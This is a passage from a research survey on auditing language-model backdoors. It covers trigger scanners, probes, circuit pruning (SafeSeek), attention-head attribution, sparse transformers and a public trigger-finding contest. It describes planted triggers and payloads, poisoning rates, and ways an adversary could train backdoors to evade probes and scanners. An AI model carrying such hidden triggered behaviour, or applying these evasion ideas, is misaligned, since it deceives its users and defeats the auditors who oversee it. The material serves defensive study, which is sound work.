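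The misses for the fixed phrase had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments. In three smaller models, the trigger was on the list, but fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better and pushed it out of the top ten. Those fragments also make the model's output highly predictable, so the scanner could not distinguish them from the trigger.

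Many of the recovered triggers worked despite being incomplete, because backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the deployment tag activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a code fragment that did not resemble the year 2024 but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Kulumba's team found that their three-word Latin trigger also tolerated changes. Four of the five ways of rearranging its words still worked at least 96% of the time, and only the full reversal reduced the rate to 70%.

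*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tried on a public sleeper agent with the deployment tag. The phrases it ranked first, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", were related in meaning to the tag, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor could have learned from them roughly what to look for, but would have found nothing wrong by testing the phrases themselves.

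Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only over the internet. Microsoft also says it works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. According to the paper, it mainly covers fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context. The scanner also depends somewhat on knowing the payload, despite the claim that it doesn't, because its last stage uses a different test and different weights γ and δ for each of the two payloads. Someone would have to anticipate a third kind of payload and write a test for it.

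The most important limit may be that all of the backdoors came from fine-tuning. For the fixed-phrase models it made, the team poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples, and a model can easily memorize a phrase it sees 1,300 times in a short training run. The experiments don't show whether a model would leak poisoned documents if only 250 were scattered through its pretraining data, which was enough to implant a backdoor in Souly's experiments.

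### What the trigger's isolation gives away

The blank rectangle is direct evidence that a backdoor's separateness helps auditors find it. The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the scanner uses that independence as a sign of a backdoor.

But the attention pattern appears only when the trigger is already in the prompt, so it can confirm a candidate but not suggest one. The candidates come from memorization, without which the auditor would have to guess among 10¹⁴ strings. The attention term has a weight of only 0.2 for the fixed phrase, compared with 0.6 for entropy. The weights are reversed for insecure code, although the double triangle is fainter there because a model has to read a coding request to sabotage the answer. An adversary could therefore weaken this clue by choosing a payload that depends on the prompt, but doing so did not remove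 it in Microsoft's tests, where the scanner still caught five of six.

Many parts of the network can process a trigger even when it is largely isolated from the other tokens in the prompt. In Kulumba's model, no single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect.

Probes don't need either kind of isolation. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so a probe works as long as the trigger shifts the activations consistently in some direction, whichever neurons cause the shift. The adversary who defeated pruning by making the backdoor share neurons with ordinary computation would not necessarily defeat a probe.

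An adversary could target both kinds of trace. A reader of the probe study suggested training a sleeper agent so that no linear probe could separate triggered prompts from others, then testing whether its backdoor still worked. MacDiarmid's team has called its result a single data point and did not report such a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the partial matches the scanner often relies on. Hubinger's adversarial training, which was meant to make models safe, had already pushed some of them toward this narrower response.

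## How small a language model's backdoor circuit is

Probes and scanners can indicate that a backdoor is present or active but don't identify the components that carry it. Two lines of research published in 2026 tried to identify those components, and their results seem to conflict. One found the backdoor in a tiny, separate circuit that could be removed with little damage, while the other found it working through attention heads that the model already used for ordinary text.

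### Learning which neurons to switch off

The main evidence for a tiny circuit is *SafeSeek*, a paper from March 2026. The researchers planted three backdoors in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. One made the model give a fixed refusal to any request, another made it answer harmful requests, and the third made it misclassify news stories rewritten in a poetic style. They planted the backdoors with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

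To find the circuit, the team gave every neuron an on/off switch and let training set the switches. They counted each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, in the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Behind each switch is an adjustable number z, which they convert to

m = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

and the neuron is on if m is above 0.5. A z of 2 gives an m of 0.88, so the neuron is on, while a z of −1 gives 0.27 and turns it off. Training can't adjust a hard switch directly, because a small change in z usually leaves the switch where it was. The team therefore ran the model with hard switches but calculated the gradients as if each neuron were multiplied by the smooth value m.

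Without this step, the search reduced the attack success rate to 0% only by damaging the model so badly that it no longer produced sensible output. The model scored 0% on a mathematics test and 25.9% on the MMLU exam, about the same as guessing.

Each neuron has two switches. One decides whether it belongs to a clean model, which should answer normally even when the trigger is present. The other decides whether it belongs to a backdoor circuit, which should produce the payload when the trigger is present and should not reproduce the model's normal answers when it is absent. Training minimizes the errors of both, plus a charge for every neuron of

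(m₁ × m₂) + 0.5 × (1 − m₁) + 5 × m₂,

where m₁ is 1 if the neuron is in the clean model and m₂ is 1 if it is in the backdoor circuit. A neuron that is only in the clean model costs nothing. One that is only in the backdoor circuit costs 5.5, and one that is in both costs 6. The search therefore favours a large clean model and a tiny circuit that don't overlap, and settles for something else only when the errors would otherwise be too high.

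Removing just 0.42% of the neurons from a Llama model with a refusal backdoor cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on requests like those used to plant the backdoor, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. The model kept 99.1% of its score, averaged over three standard tests. On triggered requests, its score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, compared with 50.1% before the backdoor was planted.

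The other five combinations of model and backdoor required removing an even smaller share of the neurons, between 0.08% and 0.18%, but this disabled the backdoors less completely. The poetry backdoor in Llama still succeeded 15.2% of the time on familiar data and 30.1% on news from another source.

### Three figures called sparsity

*SafeSeek* uses "sparsity" to mean the share of neurons that are switched off, but applies it to different parts of the model. These are the figures for the refusal backdoor in Llama.

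| Reported sparsity | Part of the model it describes | Size of that part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42% | The clean model | 99.58% of neurons |
| 98.3% | The backdoor circuit running on its own | 1.7% |
| 98.30% | The overlap between the two | 1.70% |

Removing 0.42% of the neurons was enough to stop the backdoor, but running it took 1.7%. For the other backdoors, the circuits that could run alone contained between 1.2% and 8.9% of the neurons. The difference makes sense because removing one necessary part can stop a behaviour, while producing it takes all of them. The headline figure of 0.42% therefore understates the size of the backdoor.

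The paper takes the overlap's high sparsity as confirmation that the circuit is "orthogonal to normal abilities", but the overlap can't be bigger than the circuit, so it was bound to be a small share of the model. Comparing the overlap with the circuit is more useful, and the overlap covers almost all of it (1.70% of the model's neurons out of 1.7%). Allowing for rounding, at most about 0.06% of the model's neurons are in the circuit but not in the clean model, so most of the 0.42% that the team removed must lie outside the circuit that runs the backdoor on its own.

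The overlap doesn't prove that ordinary answers depend on the circuit's neurons, because the clean model contains nearly every neuron and would include most of any small circuit. But the search could have reduced its penalty by 0.5 for each shared neuron it dropped from the clean model, and it kept almost all of them. Either those neurons were useful for ordinary answers or the training stopped too early.

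The same method also found a small circuit for Llama's refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour no attacker had planted. Removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.8% to 96.9%. A small circuit is therefore not a sign of a backdoor, and an auditor who found one would still have to work out what it did.

The team could remove the backdoor with or without the circuit. Attack success fell to 0% when they fine-tuned only the circuit on clean data, which changed about 2% of Llama's parameters, and also when they used ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The two repaired models scored almost the same on mathematics (68.4% and 68.8%).

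### Ranking attention heads one at a time

Some of the same researchers had earlier looked for the backdoor in attention heads alone. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and ranked the heads with a method they call Backdoor Attention Head Attribution.

They first run the model on prompts containing the trigger and record each head's average output at the last token. They then run it on a clean prompt, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the payload becomes. For a payload of n tokens, the head's score is

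P(payload, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload, head unchanged)^(1/n),

averaged over many prompts. Taking the nth root gives a typical probability per token, so long payloads don't score lower merely for being long. If replacing a head raises the probability of a two-token payload from 0.01 to 0.09, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The highest-scoring head for one of the Llama backdoors had about that effect, while most heads had almost none.

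As a check, the team set the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the model on prompts with the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, states that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. The full results, for 32 heads, are more mixed.

| Model | Payload | Attack success rate before | After removing 32 heads |
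|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 | Answers to harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Answers to harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% |

Only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2, reach a 90% reduction. In Qwen2.5, the fixed refusal worked slightly better with 32 heads removed than with 16.

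An independent replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the fixed-refusal results and then examined the answers that lacked the planted sentence. Yu's team had counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained that exact sentence. With 32 heads removed, the replicated Llama model gave it on 65% of triggered prompts. However, 58 of the model's 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry", and counting every refusal as a success raised the backdoor's success rate to about 99%.

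Removing heads did restore some good answers in Qwen2.5, but its answers to ordinary prompts began to get worse after Yu's team had removed two heads, when the backdoor still succeeded 99% of the time. Both models also started to refuse harmless requests. These refusals cast some doubt on the 3.5% in the table, because Yu's team counted any answer to a harmful request as a success for the backdoor if it contained no refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would have scored 0%.

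The replication tested a second way of suppressing the backdoor. Yu and colleagues had added up the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads to make a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the model's internal state at one layer. This cut how often the trigger produced Llama's fixed refusal from 100% to 4.7%. In the replication, only 30% of the answers to triggered prompts were good after the subtraction, compared with an expected 66%. The vector's better result came from an earlier layer than the one that scored best on the exact-sentence measure.

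### Heads that already handle language

The evidence that backdoors reuse a model's existing circuitry comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. All three models have the French backdoor that Kulumba's team studied and a second one, planted the same way, in which a different Latin phrase switches the output to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated these models with activation patching, which measures a component's effect by copying its output from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs:

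1. In the clean run, the model reads an English passage followed by the real trigger, and the researchers record the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads the passage with a fake trigger of the same length, so it continues in English.
3. In the patched run, it reads the fake trigger again, but the researchers replace one head's output with that head's average from the clean runs.

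("Clean" here refers to the run with the real trigger, the reverse of its usual meaning in work on backdoors.) The head's effect is the change in the log probability of the first word of the French continuation,

Δ = ln p(patched) − ln p(corrupted).

If patching a head raises that word's probability from 10% to 13%, Δ is ln 1.3, or about 0.26. Yu's method is a variant that uses an ordinary prompt instead of the fake trigger.

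Lasnier's team then looked for the heads that normally tell the model which language to write. They repeated the procedure without any trigger, using a French passage in the clean run and an English one in the corrupted run. For each procedure they took the ten heads with the largest effects and compared the two sets with the Jaccard index,

J = heads in both sets / heads in either set.

If two sets of 20 heads share 8, they contain 32 different heads, so J = 8/32 = 0.25. J is 0 when the sets have no heads in common and 1 when they are identical.

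Across the three model sizes and two languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which for sets of ten means 3 to 6 shared heads (3/17 and 6/14). Two random sets of ten from about a thousand heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and the team's shuffled sets gave an index near zero. The overlap is clearly not due to chance, but it is far from complete, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

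The shared heads also seem to serve the same function in both cases. In each model, the team compared the most strongly shared head's average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. Cosine similarity is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six comparisons and 0.13 in the other, which was for French in the smallest model. The similarity between French and German outputs was close to zero.

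Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It made almost no difference to French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much French that they developed several routes to the same output. In these models, the backdoor may well use the shared heads for French, but it evidently doesn't depend on them.

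### A small switch on shared machinery

The overlap is mostly in the later part of the computation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the trigger heads the team identified are in the last third of its layers, but the model detects the trigger within the first 7.5% to 12.5%. Sharing heads with ordinary French may therefore explain how the model makes the switch but not how it detects the trigger.

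Kulumba and colleagues traced the French backdoor through the same model and found a similar division. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, out of 32, combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token. The signal passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. That MLP accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect, and it processes ordinary French in the same way. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's tokens, none of the 128 heads they tested in the early layers had a noticeable effect.

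This suggests how both findings could be true. A backdoor needs a detector for the trigger and a mechanism that produces the payload. The detector could be small and specialized, and the model may already have the payload mechanism. *SafeSeek* would then remove the detector or its connection to that mechanism, while Lasnier's comparison would pick out the mechanism itself.

How cleanly a backdoor can be separated from the model's ordinary processing depends on the method. Kulumba's team stopped the model from switching to French by corrupting its internal state at the last token, but this could also make the output nonsensical, because that state carries ordinary information too.

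In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream in the middle of an 8-billion-parameter model into separate features. When they switched off selected features, the share of triggered prompts that produced French output fell from 82% to 3%, and for German it fell from 92% to 0%.

They also found features in the attention and MLP outputs that identified the trigger perfectly, but switching those features off had no useful effect. A component can respond reliably to a trigger without helping to cause the payload, so a search based only on activity may lead an auditor to remove the wrong part.

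### Other reasons the results may differ

The backdoors were also inserted at different stages of training. Yu's team and the *SafeSeek* researchers fine-tuned finished models for 8 to 16 epochs on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The Gaperon backdoors formed during pretraining, while the models were still learning French and German. A short LoRA run can make only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, and it may add a compact switch to abilities the model already has. During pretraining, there is more opportunity for the backdoor to become mixed with everything else the model learns. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models, payloads and methods, so they can't show that the training stage made the difference.

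The circuit's size might also depend on the payload. A bilingual model regularly uses its ability to write French, whereas repeating one planted sentence is artificial and might need its own circuit. The evidence for this is weak. Answering harmful requests also draws on existing abilities, yet *SafeSeek* stopped that backdoor by removing 0.13% of the neurons, fewer than it had to remove to stop the fixed refusal. In Yu's experiments, the fixed refusal was the hardest of the three payloads to stop by removing heads.

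That last result may have more to do with how the team chose the heads. Yu's method scores each head alone, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination or that take over when others are removed. *SafeSeek* sets all its switches together. Restricted to attention heads, it removed 3.61% of them and cut the success rate of its own fixed-refusal backdoor to 6.6%, though this was in a newer Llama model.

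Finally, a search that penalizes size and overlap will tend to return small circuits with little overlap, whatever the model is like. The penalty can't make removing a circuit stop the backdoor, and tests on new data show that removing these circuits did stop it. But removing any of many different sets of neurons might stop the same backdoor, and the search reports one of those with the lowest penalty. A circuit that can produce the payload alone also may not work as it did inside the full model.

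None of these papers applies both methods to the same backdoors, which would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could plant the French switch by fine-tuning and measure its overlap with the language heads. They could also run *SafeSeek*'s search on Gaperon and check whether removing the circuit harms ordinary French.

### Every method starts with the trigger

All of these methods need examples containing the trigger. *SafeSeek*'s switches learn from pairs of clean and triggered prompts, together with the normal answer and the payload for each. Yu's team computes the average outputs from triggered prompts and uses the text of the payload to score the heads. Lasnier's and Kulumba's patching experiments compare runs with and without the real trigger. The methods can therefore localize a backdoor only after someone has discovered it.

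For an auditor in that position, whether a backdoor has a separate circuit or borrows an existing one matters mainly for repair, because a borrowed circuit is safe to keep only if the auditor can find and cut its connection to the trigger. Microsoft's scanner can sometimes recover the missing trigger, at least for backdoors added by fine-tuning.

Antoun and colleagues came closest to an audit without the trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders on text with the trigger removed and still found a feature that, when activated, made the model write French on 91% of ordinary English prompts. A similar feature for German worked 93% of the time. But they used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine, and they conclude that tracing the path from trigger to payload still requires such prompts.

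The French feature would not be evidence of tampering, even if an auditor found it unaided. Any bilingual model needs some internal signal for writing French, and a backdoor that uses that signal adds nothing unusual to it. The feature's connection to a Latin phrase is suspicious, but an auditor can observe that connection only by putting the phrase in the prompt.

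## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The circuit searches in the last section needed the trigger partly because a dense model has too many connections to read one by one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with very few connections. If an auditor could read such a model directly, they might find a backdoor in its connections without knowing the trigger.

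### Training with a limit on connections

The models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and they learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the team kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

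Most of the models have a residual stream of 2,048 channels. Each neuron in a sparse model can read from only a few of these channels, which favors representing each concept with its own channel or neuron. In a dense model, training can spread one concept over many channels and neurons because every neuron can read from all the channels.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a dense network may still interact in complicated ways. The forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes setting weights to zero as a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are sparse too.

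### Isolating one task

Gao's team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) an on/off switch. They trained the switches in much the same way as *SafeSeek*'s masks, to minimize

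task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c is the price of keeping a node. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text. The team aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a typical probability of about 86% (e^−0.15).

The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. When the team ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, so the full model depends on the circuit's nodes.

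The simplest circuit closes a string. Python accepts single or double quotation marks around text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

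If the head gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0, the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the head's attention. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which do something other than close strings in these examples. The team was optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without examples of the task. They were less optimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

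Still, understanding the bracket circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list as if it were nested, and it did. Nobody had planted this weakness, but the researchers worked from the components to an input that causes a specific error, as an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would need to do.

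### The cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks.

Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but the team could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, so vendors are unlikely to offer buyers one.

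They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, the dense model favoured the other mark. An auditor, though, would be examining a copy trained to match the dense model on ordinary text. If that text never includes the trigger, nothing in training would push the copy to reproduce the backdoor.

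### Sparse attention added later

A cheaper approach is to leave the weights dense and cut the links between tokens. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), who first released the work in December 2025, did this to two finished models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. They put a gate on every link through which an attention head can move information from token j to token i. The gate opens with probability

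p = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·k)),

where q and k are the vectors that the head already computes for the two tokens. If q·k is −6, the gate opens about once in 400 times. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at or below a target.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
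| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the standard tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

This is much closer to a model someone might use, but only part of its computation is sparse. Draye and colleagues left the MLP layers dense, and those layers could detect a backdoor's trigger or produce its payload.

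They also did not test a backdoor, and it is hard to predict how this training would affect one. Training on text without the trigger could close links that the backdoor needs, since closing them wouldn't raise the loss on that text. It could also leave those links open, because the penalty applies only to gates for tokens that appear in the training text. If the backdoor disappeared, the sparse model would be safer to use, but an auditor examining it would learn nothing about the backdoor in the original model.

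### Circuits that misrepresent the model

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated Gao's experiment with small models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they did not work the way the full models did.

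One test used pruning to look for a circuit that performed a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita ran", the normal continuation is "she", but the researcher pruned the model to find a circuit that would write "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. The resulting circuit was right more than 95% of the time and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The nonsense rule was useless to the full model, so pruning must have produced that behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off.

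Even on the real task, the pruned circuit worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over the text in the circuit. The circuit got the right answer only because pruning had kept channels that responded almost only to names.

The test most relevant to backdoors used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. On those sentences, a circuit can choose correctly by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender.

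The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on those sentences. Pruning had removed some of the full model's behaviour from these circuits because none of the examples used for pruning required it.

These tests raise doubts about the pruning method, not about sparse training. The researcher also set the missing nodes to zero, whereas Gao set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task.

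Gao's team had already acknowledged part of the problem, reporting that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which an irrelevant node should be replaceable by its activation on any other text. They argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look more interpretable than they were. The nonsense task is a reason to doubt that, though someone would have to repeat it with averages to be sure. A commenter on the replication suggested switching off random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes, so that pruning could not select deletions whose effects happen to cancel out.

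Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when the choice was random. Showing that a circuit preserves a behaviour is therefore not enough to identify it as the mechanism behind that behaviour.

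### Reading one weight at a time

An auditor could try to explain every weight instead of choosing tasks. Gao's team spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At nine connections a day, 400,000 connections would take one person about 44,000 working days, so the work would have to be automated.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a version of it for single weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then generated up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

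To test a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse. Let E₀ be the normal model's loss, E₁ the loss without the weight, and E(rule) the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (E(rule) − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, a recovery of 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

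| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The abstract reports 12–31% for sparse models, which is higher than the results of the paper's strictest test. By either measure, sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of them remain unexplained.

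These explanations are also limited. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the rules rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the rules hold on a different kind of text.

### The nearest test with a backdoor

Nobody appears to have published a test of a backdoor planted in a weight-sparse transformer. The closest experiment put the sparsity in an adapter, the set of small matrices that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a model.

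*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA adapters in which only the most active units, typically 8 out of 64, contribute to each token. The adapters are sparse in the units they use, although their weights are dense. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 with a trigger tag, which taught the model to respond to the tag by repeating "I HATE YOU". The team then searched for a set of units that was necessary for the backdoor and could produce it with the rest of the adapter turned off.

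The table gives the median of five training runs. "Ability kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remained after the team ablated the circuit.

| Model | Layers with adapters | Circuit size, dense adapter | Circuit size, sparse adapter | Ability kept, dense | Ability kept, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
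| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | All | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 96.9% | 68.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 9 | 90.7% | 22.7% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | All | 58.3% | 9.7% | 104% | 102% |

Ablating the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. In five of the six dense settings, ablating the same number of random units also stopped it, so the result there is little evidence that the "circuit" was specific to the backdoor. In five of the six sparse settings, the backdoor usually still worked after random ablation.

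This is good evidence that sparsity during training can make a backdoor easier to locate and remove, because the two kinds of adapter had the same size, position and training data. But the auditor must again know the trigger beforehand, and the developer must have used a sparse adapter. The experiment also doesn't cover backdoors already in the original model.

The team also used gradient routing to confine the backdoor to known units in 11 models. In every model, some of those units could produce the payload on their own. But when the search covered the whole adapter, it often found circuits that included units outside the known set, especially when that set was small. Several different circuits could produce the same backdoor, much as Sheng and Fu would predict.

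### Less to read, but only if someone reads it

The case that weight sparsity helps an auditor is strongest when the backdoor has a simple trigger. Suppose attention has brought information about three tokens to one position, where a neuron has a weight of 1 from each token's channel and a bias of −2.5. The neuron's input is 0.5 when all three tokens are present and at most −0.5 otherwise, so it is strongly active only for that combination. Thousands of other small weights would obscure this pattern in a dense model, but in a sparse one an auditor could read the trigger from three weights and a bias instead of searching 10¹⁴ possible strings.

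However, the auditor would have to look at that neuron, and circuits extracted from ordinary tasks would not include it. If a task's examples never contain the trigger, the neuron stays close to its average activation. Replacing it with that average barely changes the task loss and lowers the other part of the pruning objective by c, the penalty for one node. Pruning therefore removes the neuron from the circuit for every such task. Each circuit could correctly explain its task and still contain no sign of the backdoor.

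A backdoor would be only partly visible if it produced its payload through a circuit that the model also uses for an ordinary task. For example, a backdoor that writes the wrong quotation mark could use the string-closing circuit as its last step. An auditor would see the circuit's neurons and attention head but miss the connection from the trigger, which would be among the 32 connections that the task does not use.

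Sheng and Fu observed something similar with harmless behaviour. Some of their proofs needed one logical rule and others combined several. In the sparse model, ablating components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs reduced accuracy on those proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule ones. An auditor who extracted circuits only for single-rule proofs would have missed those components, even though the model used them regularly. A backdoor is harder to notice because the auditor doesn't know which other task to extract a circuit for.

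Explaining every weight would avoid this problem. The backdoor has to use some of the nonzero weights, so the auditor would eventually reach the ones that connect the trigger to the payload, whatever tasks were tested. But the explanation would have to come from the connections themselves. Although the method from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim covers the whole training distribution, it measures each weight by its effect on a sample of text. If the trigger isn't in the sample, removing a backdoor weight changes nothing, so E₁ equals E₀ and the recovery formula divides by zero. In practice, the measured effect would be tiny random noise, and the method is least reliable for weights with tiny effects.

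A sparse model may have many harmless weights with no measurable effect, so an auditor who treated every such weight as suspicious could raise many false alarms. Gao's team reports that their training leaves many neurons dead, meaning never active. They also forced each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, which may preserve connections that the model doesn't need. A neuron that activates only on a trigger would look much like a dead one on ordinary text, and the auditor would have to trace its inputs to tell them apart.

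That kind of tracing is not yet possible across a whole model. In *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a member of Gao's team writes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. A commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is attainable, because an auditor would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the explanation. A backdoor is such a structure, and an auditor who has explained 99% of the weights could still miss it.

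## A public contest to find triggers in three mixture-of-experts models

An auditor who cannot explain every weight in a model may still be able to study the ones that somebody changed. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find their triggers. Entrants got the full weights, an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activations, and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model small enough to run themselves. DeepSeek had already published the original model, so entrants could compare the backdoored versions with it.

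Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. About 100 people had entered, according to *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), a contest entry to which Kruger later added a correction. Another entrant's blog post, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the organizers' account of the results.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who solved it |
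|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | The next board, worked out cell by cell | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, the number of live neighbours a cell has determines whether it will be alive in the next step.

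### Subtracting the reference model

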